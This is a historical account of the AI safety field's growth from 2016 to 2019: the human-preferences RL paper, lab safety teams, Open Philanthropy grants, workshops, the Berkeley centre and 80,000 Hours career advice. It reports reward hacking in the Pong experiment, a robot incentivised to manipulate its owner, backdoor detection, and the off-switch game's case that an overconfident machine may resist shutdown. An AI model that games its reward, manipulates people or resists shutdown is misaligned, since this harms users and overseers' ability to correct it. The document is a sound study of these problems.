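P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and if A's total is higher by one, the probability rises to about 73%. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible. The gap between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other. To allow for mistakes, Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time.

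They first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward, which they hid from the agent. On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. With 5,500 human comparisons, the agent beat ordinary reinforcement learning at Enduro, a driving game, but failed to get past the first level of Q*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to judge.

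In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright, a task with no existing reward, from 900 comparisons made in less than an hour. Amodei and Ziegler both said a few hundred in their interviews, but the published figure is 900. Christiano and colleagues gave the feedback for the backflip themselves, while contractors who knew nothing of the method gave it for most of the tasks with hidden rewards. The backflip shows that people can teach a behaviour they cannot easily specify, but the contractors' results are better evidence that non-experts can do the teaching.

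In one test, a program that compared clips by the game's true score replaced the human judges and made all its comparisons at the start of training. Some agents playing Pong then learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up the same rally indefinitely. Leike explained in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) that as the agent changes, the predictor meets situations unlike those it learned from, and it keeps giving confident scores when it can no longer predict what people want. The experiment had reproduced distributional shift and reward hacking, two of the five concrete problems.

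"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" lists Christiano and Amodei under OpenAI, and Leike, Martic and Legg under DeepMind. The other author, Tom Brown, has no listed affiliation, although OpenAI had announced him as a new employee in January 2017. He had previously co-founded a social start-up and been its chief technology officer.

NIPS accepted "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" for its 2017 conference, so a safety team had now published at a venue that mattered for machine learning careers. Reviewers could judge the paper as ordinary machine learning because its method solved tasks that existing methods could not, and did so cheaply. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They described the safety motive briefly in the introduction,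 citing Bostrom and Russell. This framing made the paper easy to accept, but some readers did not see its connection to AGI. Amodei said that some people told him they now understood what safety work could be, while others considered it just machine learning. He and Christiano planned to address those doubts with further papers. The method, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback, later became a standard way to train chatbots.

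### What the jobs offered and what they asked

Amodei told Wiblin's listeners that machine learning was probably among the best-paid and most secure careers they could choose, even for altruistic reasons. He gave no salaries, but the laboratories were hiring in a market where, by Thornhill's figure, a specialist in Silicon Valley earned $400,000. Safety researchers could also move to other machine learning work, because it used the same skills. One of Amodei's colleagues had recently left OpenAI to run all of Tesla's AI work.

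He thought industrial laboratories were "winning the talent war" partly because they had more money and computing power than universities. Their safety researchers also had colleagues working on the most capable systems of the day. Leike considered it a perk of DeepMind that he could watch projects from the inside, such as its attempt to play the strategy game StarCraft. Olsson had found her PhD solitary and slow, and preferred working in a group that got results quickly. She and Ziegler said they were learning more than they would have in a PhD. OpenAI and DeepMind let their safety staff publish, so recruits did not have to give up an academic reputation.

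The teams wanted people who were already very good at machine learning. Amodei said that OpenAI did not lower its machine learning standards "at all" for someone who wanted to work on safety. He also wanted a deep interest in getting machines to do what people want, beyond a wish that self-driving cars would not crash. Many people had that interest, but strong machine learning skills were scarce. Leike said the same of DeepMind in March 2018, recommending a machine learning PhD because his team most lacked people with one or with equivalent experience. Google Brain's residency and OpenAI's Fellows programme trained some people who did not yet meet the standard.

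Candidates did not need a PhD if they could show equivalent ability. Olah, for example, had never been to university. OpenAI's requirements also loosened as its research direction became clearer. In 2017 Amodei wanted people who could set their own direction in a field with little literature and no agreed measure of success. By November 2018 the team was advertising for a software engineer, who needed no machine learning experience, to do work such as building a website for collecting human feedback and making experiments run faster. Ziegler estimated that about 75% of a researcher's work was the same as an engineer's. He took over the programming, which gave Christiano and Irving more time to think about what to try next.

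Olsson and Ziegler both ruled out DeepMind because they did not want to move to London. So few teams were hiring that this preference could remove half of a candidate's options.

### The credibility objection

Some people who worried about catastrophic risk objected that safety staff might make things worse. OpenAI and DeepMind were competing to build the technology that the staff feared. A safety team makes a laboratory look responsible to governments, the public, and talented researchers who might otherwise hesitate to join. If the team is too small to change what the laboratory builds, it improves the laboratory's reputation without reducing the danger.

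OpenAI's staffing gave this argument some support. In July 2017 its safety team made up less than 5% of its staff, and most of the others were working to make AI more capable. The safety team's research could also help with that work, because learning from preferences let agents do things they could not do before. Amodei said that he was not trying to slow AI progress and that his work might even speed it up "a little bit", though he thought the effect was probably minor.

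At least one outsider judged OpenAI partly by whether it employed safety researchers. In January 2021, soon after OpenAI (2020) announced that Amodei was leaving, a commenter in the online discussion *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* took his and others' departures as a sign that the company was having "more of a negative impact on AI risk".

The laboratories' staff replied that safety research had to happen where people were building the most advanced systems. According to Amodei, OpenAI's general view was that researchers needed to be at the forefront of AI to study its safety properly, and that a laboratory at the forefront would be better placed to put safety methods into the final system. On this view, if cautious people stayed away, the same laboratories would build the same systems with less knowledge of how they could fail. The Pong result gives some support to the claim that safety research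 requires advanced systems, since the researchers found the problem only by training a modern system.

Amodei also thought safety researchers could make a race less likely. He had known some of DeepMind's founders for years, and the preferences paper was partly an attempt to get OpenAI and DeepMind used to working together. He thought friends could settle disagreements before fear took over. He hoped other companies and governments would cooperate too as AI became more powerful, but said this was "not an easy thing".

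The reply depends most on how much influence the staff had. Ziegler said that the rest of OpenAI respected its safety team, and that the more people there who thought about the long term, the better. He expected his colleagues at least to listen to him, which is much less influence than being able to stop a project. Olsson told Wiblin and Harris that, for people who joined a laboratory hoping to improve it, belonging to the organisation and "abstractly caring about something is not an impact plan". She wanted them to learn what leads organisations to make safe or unsafe decisions, and then to get into positions to make those decisions themselves.

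## Grants to professors and workshops at conferences, 2016–2019

OpenAI and DeepMind filled their safety teams mostly with people who were already concerned about AI safety and had the technical skill to work on it, but there were few such people. Universities could train more through their PhD programmes, and from 2016 Open Philanthropy gave professors large grants to do this. Over the same years, a small group of researchers, several of whom received those grants, ran safety workshops at the main machine learning conferences.

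### Professors, students and venues

Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grant-making on AI, had co-written the research priorities that accompanied the 2015 open letter. In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a talk to effective altruists, Dewey (2017) described a funding problem made up of "different chickens and eggs". A research field needs professors who can take on students, students who want to work on its problems, and venues where both can learn which questions matter. Students cannot easily choose a topic that no professor will supervise. Professors have little reason to take up a topic that no student asks about and no venue publishes, and nobody can fill a workshop until people are doing the research. A funder could help by supporting all three at once.

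Dewey was more confident that this plan would work for technical research than for AI strategy, the study of what governments and companies should do as AI advances. Machine learning departments already had people with the skills that alignment research needed, so money could have a direct effect. He knew of no academic field that combined the skills AI strategy needed, and said Open Philanthropy was "not really sure" how to build one.

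Dewey shared Karnofsky's view that transformative AI might be near, and his team favoured work that would be useful if advanced AI arrived within about 20 years. He thought the academic plan to train PhD students met that standard. He said its value over many decades was obvious, but it was also among the best ways to have experts ready soon, because PhD students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills and could start on the new problems at once.

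Dewey also considered what would happen if the effort proved unnecessary. Some researchers had told him that ordinary progress in AI would solve alignment. If they were right, Open Philanthropy would have built a field whose problems were easier than expected, which seemed "pretty good" to him. Some critics of the laboratories, who feared that safety research also speeds up AI, would have been less comfortable with that outcome.

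The field's growth also appealed as a goal because it was measurable. A funder cannot compare the next century with and without its grants, but it can track how many people work on a subject and how good their work is. Dewey said that growth gave Open Philanthropy something to check, but that it was not certain to be the right goal.

### Grants through long acquaintance

Dewey chose professors and talked to them at length, rather than holding an open competition like the Future of Life Institute's, because the problems he cared about were "a little bit unusual and a little bit difficult to communicate about". An open call might have brought in more of the repackaged proposals that the institute had warned applicants against.

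According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang* (2017), Liang, a machine learning professor at Stanford, first received $25,000 in March 2017 so that he could spend time on discussions with Open Philanthropy. He then wrote a description of the problems he wanted to study, why they mattered and how he might make progress. Two technical advisers reviewed it and recommended the grant, although they disagreed with Liang, and with each other, about the value of some parts. Open Philanthropy made the larger award in May and left his choice of topics fairly open. It planned a detailed conversation every six months and informal ones about once a month. Liang had already convinced Dewey that one line of research Dewey had doubted was probably useful.

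The method took a lot of staff time and favoured people the staff could easily get to know. Liang supervised the PhD of Jacob Steinhardt, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy who later received a grant himself.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (Stuart Russell) | $5,555,550 over five years | Launch an academic centre for AI safety |
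| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 over four years | Research on AI safety and alignment by Liang and three students |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms (Yoshua Bengio) | $2,400,000 over four years | Technical research on potential risks from advanced AI |
| October 2017 | Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan, Berkeley | $1,450,016 over four years | Research on how badly specified objectives make robots misbehave |
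| November 2018 | Pieter Abbeel and Aviv Tamar, Berkeley | $1,145,000 over three years | Research on generative models for robustness and interpretability |
| December 2019 | Jacob Steinhardt, Berkeley | $1,111,000 over three years | Students' research on robustness, value learning and combining people's preferences |

The amounts match the funder's records. Open Philanthropy doesn't give a date for Steinhardt's grant, so the date here comes from *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research (2019)* (2019), published by Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — AI safety research (2018)* (2018) covers the award to Abbeel and Tamar. The two organisations give different award dates for the Montreal grant, which Good Ventures' *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) dates to May.

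These six grants total $13.0 million, almost twice what the Future of Life Institute awarded to 37 teams. About 71% of the money went to Berkeley, where Dragan and Abbeel held separate grants and were also founding members of Russell's centre. Open Philanthropy had chosen to fund a few places heavily rather than search widely for new people.

Most of the professors committed only part of their time. Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the funded work. According to Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — AI Safety Research* (2017), Levine and Dragan would each give the same share, with help from four graduate students. Together the two grants supported about seven students for four years, at roughly $100,000 per student per year, including the professors' share of the cost. That is a third of what AI Impacts assumed for a safety researcher in industry. Dewey expected much of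 the good research to come from students and was also preparing a fellowship that would pay them directly.

### Founding the Berkeley centre

Russell's centre was the largest of these projects and the one that most clearly needed the money. Open Philanthropy (2016) listed his other funding as about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the American military research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity. Russell had already committed most of this money, or soon would, and did not plan to announce a centre without substantial new funds. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation for $7 million to $10 million, but competition for those grants was intense and the decision was months away.

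Open Philanthropy thought Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any mainstream academic of similar seniority. It also wanted to fund a centre because its research on how philanthropists had built earlier fields suggested that the successful ones very often founded academic centres. It hoped that researchers curious about AI safety would find colleagues there, and that a well-funded group at a major university would make the subject an accepted part of machine learning.

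The grant averaged $1.1 million a year over five years, less than the $1.5 million to $2 million that Russell thought the centre could spend in its first year. He thought it could eventually use $7 million a year. The staff recorded a 50% chance that the centre would meet a fairly modest target: within two years it would be spending at least $2 million annually, and at least one of their technical advisers would consider its reputation reasonably good.

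### Workshops on reliability and alignment

A conference workshop usually lasts a day and has its own organisers, invited talks and papers. Its papers are easier to get accepted than main conference papers and count for less in a career, but a student can show unfinished work and meet others interested in the same problem. Dewey considered workshops a good way to build a community.

The workshop Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild ran at least three times. Steinhardt (2016) called for papers for the first, at ICML in New York in June 2016. He organised the second, at NIPS that December, with Dylan Hadfield-Menell of Berkeley, Adrian Weller of Cambridge, David Duvenaud of Toronto and Liang. ICML (2017) lists Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt, Weller and Smitha Milli as organisers of the third, in August 2017.

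The announcement for *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, a December 2016 NeurIPS workshop, raises the question of when a system that has worked well will continue to do so, with self-driving cars and automated surgical assistants as examples. It never mentions catastrophic risk, but one of its questions is about systems operating at such a scale that people can no longer monitor them, which is close to the scalable oversight problem in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". CSER, the existential risk centre at Cambridge, co-sponsored the workshop and described all 29 of its papers as AI safety, though an author could easily have submitted one without thinking of it that way.

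On 9 December 2017, Steinhardt, Hadfield-Menell, Duvenaud, Dragan and David Krueger, the Montreal student who had argued with Bengio about AI risk, ran a NIPS workshop with a more explicit title, *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*. They asked how to build systems that reliably do what a user intends, and how to match the systems' behaviour to the goals of society at large. They listed three subjects: learning complicated rewards from people, making systems reliable in unfamiliar conditions, and coping with the limited information and reasoning of both machines and people. Jan Leike of DeepMind spoke on *Learning Reward Functions*, Owain Evans, a researcher at FHI, on *Machine Learning for Human Deliberative Judgment*, and Ian Goodfellow, a leading researcher on adversarial examples, on *Adversarial Robustness for Aligned AI*. The programme put people who worried about advanced AI alongside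 a prominent mainstream researcher, but the organisers' description still did not mention catastrophe.

### How much of it concerned the long term

The best figures come from a workshop in May 2019 at ICLR, a major deep learning conference. The organisers wanted to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Krakovna (2019), one of the organisers, reported in *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* that about 100 people came. Of the 35 accepted papers, five dealt with long-term safety or value alignment and 14 with adversarial examples. The remaining 16 covered interpretability, safe reinforcement learning, other kinds of robustness, fairness, verification and privacy. Half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, so the number accepted on that topic did not simply reflect the organisers' preferences.

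In 2017, Dewey had shown his audience an adversarial picture of a panda, calling it a good simple example of a system failing to do what its makers intended but "not a full picture" of misalignment. Krueger and his co-authors studied something closer to the larger problem in one of the five long-term papers at ICLR. A household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could make its predictions more accurate by waking the owner early. They demonstrated this incentive to change the person in experiments and showed a way to avoid it.

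Krakovna reports that the workshop's panels found overlaps. For example, a system that exploits its reward can be seen as finding an adversarial example for the reward function. Participants also warned that although near-term and long-term problems are often similar, solutions to the near-term ones may not be general enough to help with value alignment. That warning applies directly to Open Philanthropy's plan.

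Two other workshops in 2019 drew on a different community. Huáscar Espinoza of France's atomic energy commission and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge helped organise both. *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2019) had an editor from the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* (Espinoza, Yu and colleagues, 2019), from the August workshop at IJCAI, another general AI conference, had editors from the defence company Thales and the Future of Life Institute. Both workshops held a session on automated driving, where engineers had practical reasons to care about safety whatever they thought of superintelligence.

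CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* counts 22 papers at the AAAI workshop in January. An IBM team won the best paper prize for a method of detecting backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a network misbehave. The list in dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019* (2019) reaches 22 only if it includes the paper from Peter Eckersley's invited talk on why an AGI should not have a utility function. Judging by titles, only that paper and the two in a session on "New Paradigms in AI and AGI Safety" were clearly about long-term alignment, which is about one in seven, the same proportion as at ICLR.

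The IJCAI workshop had 20 papers and an invited talk, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2019* (2019). A session on reinforcement learning included two papers from DeepMind's safety researchers, one on penalising side effects and the other on modelling proposals for AGI safety. Hadfield-Menell co-wrote a third, on agents that avoid unnecessary changes to their surroundings. These researchers already worked on AI safety, so the workshop gave them a wider audience but did not recruit them. A funder that measured the field's growth by counting papers at safety workshops would mostly have counted work on the reliability of present-day systems.

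### What the Berkeley centre produced

By September 2020 the Center for Human-Compatible AI had nine faculty investigators and about 25 PhD students, along with postdocs, undergraduates and interns. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2020) wrote that the centre sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences because its ideas would have little effect if they stayed within a small AI safety community. He believed the papers had helped make AI safety respectable. He was reporting on his own centre, but acceptances at NeurIPS, ICML and IJCAI are evidence that outside reviewers took the work seriously.

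The centre's main idea was the assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing exactly what they are, and learns about them from the person's behaviour. One paper, "The Off-Switch Game" (2017), used this uncertainty to explain why a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a machine thinks that an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Its options are:

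- acting at once, worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average;
- switching itself off, worth 0;
- proposing the action and letting the owner decide, worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, if the owner allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The machine does best by leaving the decision to the owner. If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing from asking. Russell acknowledges that, as a result, a machine that wrongly believes it knows people's preferences perfectly can still resist shutdown.

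Russell was already working on this subject before Open Philanthropy made its grant. His Future of Life Institute project was about it, and he had written the first assistance-game paper with Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and Dragan. Dragan, a roboticist, went on to co-author most of the centre's papers on the subject. The grant let the small group take on many more students.

Russell also reached students outside Berkeley through his textbook with Peter Norvig. The fourth edition, published in 2020, covers much of the centre's technical work and the dangers of giving machines fixed objectives. Almost 1,500 universities used the book. It probably introduced the problem to far more future researchers than the centre could train, though Russell might have made the same revisions without the grant.

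CHAI (2021) announced that Hadfield-Menell had become an assistant professor at MIT and that Karthika Mohan, a departing postdoc, would become one at Oregon State. Another graduate was joining the self-driving car company Cruise, and two research engineers were leaving, one for Google Research and the other for a master's degree. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) named four more new PhDs, who went to DeepMind, Carnegie Mellon, a postdoctoral post at Berkeley and FAR.ai, a new organisation for AI safety research. Three of these nine became professors and could supervise their own students, as Dewey's plan required. Only the one at FAR.ai had joined an organisation devoted to AI safety, but Hadfield-Menell had written his thesis on alignment and could continue that work at MIT.

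Open Philanthropy was satisfied enough to renew its support in January 2021. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021) lists the new grant as $11,955,246 over five years, more than double the first. Open Philanthropy also gave Liang another $1.5 million over three years, having said in 2017 that it would consider how well his group brought students into the field.

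### Bengio and the Montreal grant

Unlike Russell, Bengio did not work mainly on AI safety. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research* (2017) explained that many of the most talented machine learning researchers passed through his laboratory before moving to other universities or companies. If students there came to regard safety as a normal topic, they would take that view with them.

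The institute already had plenty of money. Bengio said that he could productively use only another $400,000 a year for safety research, and Open Philanthropy gave him that amount for four years. The other $800,000 of the grant went to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup, professors at McGill University. Some technical advisers had doubts about Bengio's research plan, but Open Philanthropy left him free to change it and encouraged his students to talk to other safety researchers. Open Philanthropy would probably not renew the grant in 2020 if he spent half or more of the money on directions it did not find promising.

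Bengio had already become more sympathetic by the time of the award. In *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, an online discussion, one commenter recalled that Bengio had been "pretty dismissive of the whole issue" three years earlier, and credited a Future of Life Institute conference with changing his mind. Another said that Krueger ran AI safety meetups at the institute and had played a significant part. Neither commenter could know for certain, but their accounts fit Krueger's memory of long arguments on the laboratory's mailing list. Open Philanthropy reported finding much common ground with Bengio before it gave him any money.

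Bengio remained interested in AI safety but did not make it his main work during the grant. His best-known research in those years still aimed to make deep learning more capable, for example by enabling networks to reason more deliberately. In 2019 he praised Russell's book *Human Compatible* for addressing "a fundamental challenge for humanity". In 2023, about two years after the grant was due to end, he began to warn publicly that AI could cause human extinction. He said that ChatGPT and the speed of recent progress had made him reconsider. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that develops AI systems designed to be safe.

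The timing makes it hard to credit Open Philanthropy with that change. The grant paid for research and for regular conversations with people who took catastrophic risk seriously, which may have made it easier for Bengio to reconsider when the technology surprised him. But Krueger was already providing such conversations. He also helped produce some of the institute's clearest work on long-term risk, including a report with Critch, a researcher at Russell's centre. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) examined how AI might threaten humanity's survival over the next century and how technical research could reduce the danger. Krueger had entered machine learning because of that danger, years before the grant.

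The McGill half of the project comes closer to testing whether money could interest mainstream researchers. Within two years of the award, Precup had co-authored a paper at each of the 2019 safety workshops at AAAI and IJCAI. One was about measuring the similarity between two situations in the same decision problem, and the other was about learning safe policies for clinical trials. A machine learning professor could have chosen either topic without any concern about advanced AI. Open Philanthropy later gave the Montreal institute, by then called Mila, another $2 million over two years for AI safety research.

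## Career advice from 80,000 Hours, 2015–2019

Open Philanthropy's grants paid for places in PhD programmes, but many people who worried about AI did not know how to get a place or whether they needed one. Some turned to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that Benjamin Todd co-founded in Oxford in 2011 and built up from a student society. It researches which careers do the most good and gives advice online and in person. It is named after the approximate number of hours in a working life. In his career advice book *80,000 Hours*, Todd (2017) reported that the organisation had reached a million readers and raised $1.3 million in donations.

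### The case for a PhD

For its 2015 review, 80,000 Hours spoke to leading academics, the head of MIRI and managers at AI companies. It wanted to give practical guidance to people already convinced that AI was dangerous. It did not try to judge the danger itself, and referred readers to Bostrom and GiveWell for that. It called a PhD "a natural next step" but thought some people could skip it. It also thought economists, philosophers and historians could contribute, because the field needed forecasts and strategy as well as technical research.

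The advice assumed that the field lacked people more than money. In a 2017 profile of the problem, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world worked directly on AI safety, and that spending would reach $9 million that year, up from $3 million in 2015. 80,000 Hours had warned in 2015 that the shortage of people was recent and that money might become scarce again. Wiblin put the chance of a serious AI catastrophe within a century at 1% to 10%, and guessed that doubling the effort would reduce that risk by about 1%, for example from 5% to 4.95%. Like Karnofsky, he relied on the size of the possible loss to argue that such a small reduction was worth a career.

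In June 2017, Richard Batty made the case for a doctorate in 80,000 Hours' *Machine Learning PhDs*. Graduates could do technical safety research, or go into AI policy, where the degree would give them credibility. If they changed their minds about AI, they could apply the same skills to other problems, such as spotting hospital patients at risk of septic shock. They could also take a well-paid job and donate part of their salary. Batty put the median pay of a machine learning engineer at $150,000 a year, and expected people with PhDs to earn more.

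The main drawback of a PhD was its length, five or six years in America and about four in Britain, on low pay. Students who dropped out lost most of the benefit. Batty also warned that doctoral students often struggled with isolation and with organising their own work. If transformative AI had a real chance of arriving by 2036, as Karnofsky thought, six years of study would take up a large part of the time left before then.

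Batty found that graduate admission depended almost entirely on showing the ability to do good research. He advised applicants to publish one or two papers before finishing their previous degree, and to delay finishing it if they had not at least completed a paper. Applicants also needed recommendations from researchers the admissions committee would know. Grades mattered much less, and raising an American GPA above about 3.6 out of 4 hardly helped. Departments were receiving record numbers of applications, so he expected the standard to rise.

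He suggested that readers test their suitability before committing, starting with whatever took the least time. They could talk to current students, then take an online course, enter programming competitions and try to reproduce the results of published papers. A summer research internship or a master's degree would be a longer trial. These tests show whether someone enjoys the work and can do it. In these years 80,000 Hours also asked whether a person could do well in a top-20 programme, which mostly shows whether a laboratory or university might want them.

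### A direct route for engineers

In March 2018 Leike was still recommending a PhD to listeners of Wiblin and Harris' podcast. That November, Wiblin and Harris interviewed Olsson and Ziegler, who had become engineers without finishing their PhDs. *ML engineering for AI safety & robustness* (2018), a guide by Olsson and 80,000 Hours staff, accompanied the interview.

Olsson explained to Wiblin and Harris why a shorter route had opened. For some safety problems, teams now knew what they wanted to build and needed more people to build it. Researchers working on adversarial examples agreed on the questions, the tools and what counted as progress, so a competent newcomer could contribute without first inventing a research direction. She thought that field would soon have to move on to more realistic threats. Other problems were still so poorly understood that only an experienced researcher was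 likely to find a way to approach them, and adding programmers would not help.

An engineer could also work on someone else's research agenda. When Ziegler went to Stanford, he wanted to work on AI safety "in the abstract" but had no question he was eager to answer, and he feared that finding one would take a long time. At OpenAI he had to judge which team's approach was most promising, but he did not have to devise one. Olsson advised anyone who still wanted a PhD to spend some time first on work that nobody had structured for them, and to start the PhD with a goal, even if they later dropped it.

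Her guide began with the prerequisites. Readers needed a technical degree or comparable experience, an interest in AI safety, and usually a willingness to move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area. They also had to program well enough to pass an interview for a software engineering job at Google. Some jobs at OpenAI, MIRI and Ought, a small research nonprofit, did not require machine learning experience, so people who met these conditions could apply for them immediately.

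Anyone aiming for a machine learning job had to learn the basics next. Olsson suggested first reading two engineers' accounts of the daily work, because debugging a learning algorithm is unlike ordinary debugging. A faulty algorithm may run without crashing and still learn badly. Readers who were still interested could take an online course for a few hours a week, or ask their employer to let them spend a fifth of their time on machine learning. A laptop was enough for simple problems.

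The main part of the training was at least 200 hours of implementing and debugging algorithms, which is five weeks of full-time work or twenty weeks at ten hours a week. Olsson told readers to choose a subfield relevant to the laboratory they hoped to join, such as deep reinforcement learning or interpretability. They should read a few dozen of that subfield's most important papers and write their own versions of a few basic algorithms. They did not need to invent anything, keep up with the latest papers or work on safety yet. She thought well-known algorithms were probably better to learn from, and the finished programs would be evidence to show in an interview.

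80,000 Hours also advised people at this stage to email the team they wanted to join and describe exactly what they planned to study. The team's manager might suggest better material or tell them which skills they would not need for the job. People who had to leave a job to study could apply for a grant from an EA fund.

The last step was to apply. DeepMind and OpenAI were hiring engineers with machine learning experience, and Russell's centre at Berkeley offered visiting posts of one or two years. Olsson advised people applying to large laboratories to name the research area they wanted, after checking that somebody there worked on it. Rejected applicants could gain experience elsewhere and move into safety later, or try for a one-year residency. Olsson expected ordinary research engineering jobs at other industrial laboratories to be harder to get than posts on AGI safety teams. Amodei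 had said in 2017 that OpenAI did not lower its standards for safety recruits, but a safety post could still be easier to get if fewer qualified people applied.

### Daniel Ziegler's six weeks

Ziegler became interested in AI safety through effective altruism while studying computer science at MIT. His undergraduate research was in formal verification, where he helped prove that a file system would never lose a user's data. Stanford admitted him to a machine learning PhD although he had almost no experience in the subject. He went on leave after two weeks because he had too much to catch up on, had no research plan, and had received a false alarm about his heart from a genetic test. He took a couple of months to think, and helped a little with a project at Russell's centre.

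In January 2018 he decided to become a research engineer and asked Amodei how to prepare for a job on OpenAI's safety team. On Amodei's advice, he and a housemate studied deep reinforcement learning full-time for about six weeks. They read 20 to 30 of the roughly 50 key papers on a list that Josh Achiam, also on the safety team, had compiled. Each paper took about an hour and a half to read and half an hour to discuss.

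Ziegler and his housemate spent more of their time writing programs, implementing algorithms from two families. In Q-learning, a system estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods instead adjust the system's behaviour directly, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. They tried each algorithm on an easy task, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, before moving on to harder ones such as the Atari game Breakout.

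When an algorithm half worked, they looked for bugs instead of just trying different settings. They reread the code and measured things such as how random the system's choices were, since a system that stops varying its actions too early may never find better ones. They kept working on one algorithm, PPO, until it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's published version. This required studying small details of OpenAI's code, including how it processed images before passing them to the system.

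Each algorithm took between two and ten days, but they could work on several at once while experiments ran, so adding up those days would count some of the time twice. A better estimate subtracts the 40 to 60 hours spent on papers from the total hours. Ziegler did not record his total and sometimes programmed for 12 hours a day, so the table shows both an ordinary working week and a long one.

| Activity | Hours at 40 a week | Hours at 60 a week |
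|---|---|---|
| Reading and discussing papers | 40–60 | 40–60 |
| Programming, debugging and revising the basics | 180–200 | 300–320 |
| Total over six weeks | 240 | 360 |

He spent at most a quarter of his time on the papers. If he worked 40 hours a week, he had close to the 200 hours for programming that Olsson gave as a minimum, and if he worked longer weeks, he had well over that.

OpenAI and MIRI both offered Daniel Ziegler jobs, and he chose OpenAI. He told Wiblin and Harris that he had succeeded by practising exactly what the job would require, though he wished he had spent a little more time on concepts and mathematics. His training suited OpenAI particularly well because it concentrated on reinforcement learning. Olsson warned that "AI safety" covered very different kinds of work, and six weeks of programming would not have prepared anyone for decision theory research at MIRI.

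Wiblin compared the six weeks with the four to seven years that a PhD might have taken. This comparison overstates the shortcut. Ziegler would have hoped to do useful safety research during a PhD, and afterwards he could have applied for jobs leading research. He had also been programming for many years before the six weeks.

Ziegler and Olsson both expected that other people could repeat his success, but his case cannot show how many. 80,000 Hours interviewed him because he had got the job, and listeners would have heard the same interview even if 20 other programmers had spent the same six weeks and OpenAI had rejected them all. Ziegler was also an unusual candidate. Stanford had accepted him for a PhD before he tried the alternative, and the man who ran the team had advised him personally. Olsson had spent three years on a PhD and left with a master's degree. She found her job at OpenAI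 by writing to Greg Brockman, a co-founder she knew slightly from MIT.

80,000 Hours did not publish a success rate with the guide. In a career review from October 2021, it reported that it had advised more than 100 people on technical AI safety careers and that several were working at leading centres. Those figures do not give a success rate either, because some of the others may still have been studying. Wiblin asked listeners to the 2018 interview to report whether the organisation had changed their careers, partly because its donors wanted to know, but people who had tried the advice and failed had less reason to answer.

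### Advice for very few readers

In November 2019 a reader named Aidan complained on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, that 80,000 Hours' advice suited hardly anyone. At the time, the organisation recommended nine "priority paths", including technical AI safety research. Aidan called them some of the most competitive careers in the world. He guessed that 99% of people were not good enough to program for Google or enter a top-30 PhD programme, and so had almost no chance in any of them. He accepted that the organisation was probably right to concentrate on the strongest candidates, since good advice takes a lot of time to give. But he said he had become happier, and less anxious about his status, once he stopped expecting it to tell him what to do.

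Brenton Mayer of 80,000 Hours replied to Aidan in a comment included in *All of brentonmayer's Comments + Replies*. Mayer agreed that a high-impact career takes independent thought and that no career advice applies to everyone, but he thought Aidan had read the priority paths too narrowly. The paths included people still in graduate school or building up experience, and people outside the most competitive posts. The AI policy path alone had 161 vacancies on the organisation's job board. Mayer also pointed to its general career-planning advice, which did not depend on joining a priority path. He conceded that a concrete list of top careers attracts readers more than general advice does, and said the staff had no great answer to that.

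80,000 Hours' in-person advising supports Aidan's description. According to *What will 80,000 Hours provide and not provide*, the organisation advised about 200 people in 2019, at three to four hours each, and could speak to only about a fifth of applicants. It reserved almost all of these places for people with at least a 5% chance of succeeding in a priority path or a similar one. At that threshold, 19 out of 20 people would fail. A movement that can send many people to try for very valuable jobs may benefit even if few succeed, but most of those people will be disappointed.

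In a reply to *Towards better EA career advice*, another critical post, 80,000 Hours staff admitted that highlighting extremely competitive jobs might demotivate many readers. They said the organisation could either help a large share of graduates do more good or concentrate on filling the most urgent skill gaps. In *Advice on how to read our advice*, Todd (2019) told readers that the organisation wrote mainly for ambitious high achievers and that its positions might change.

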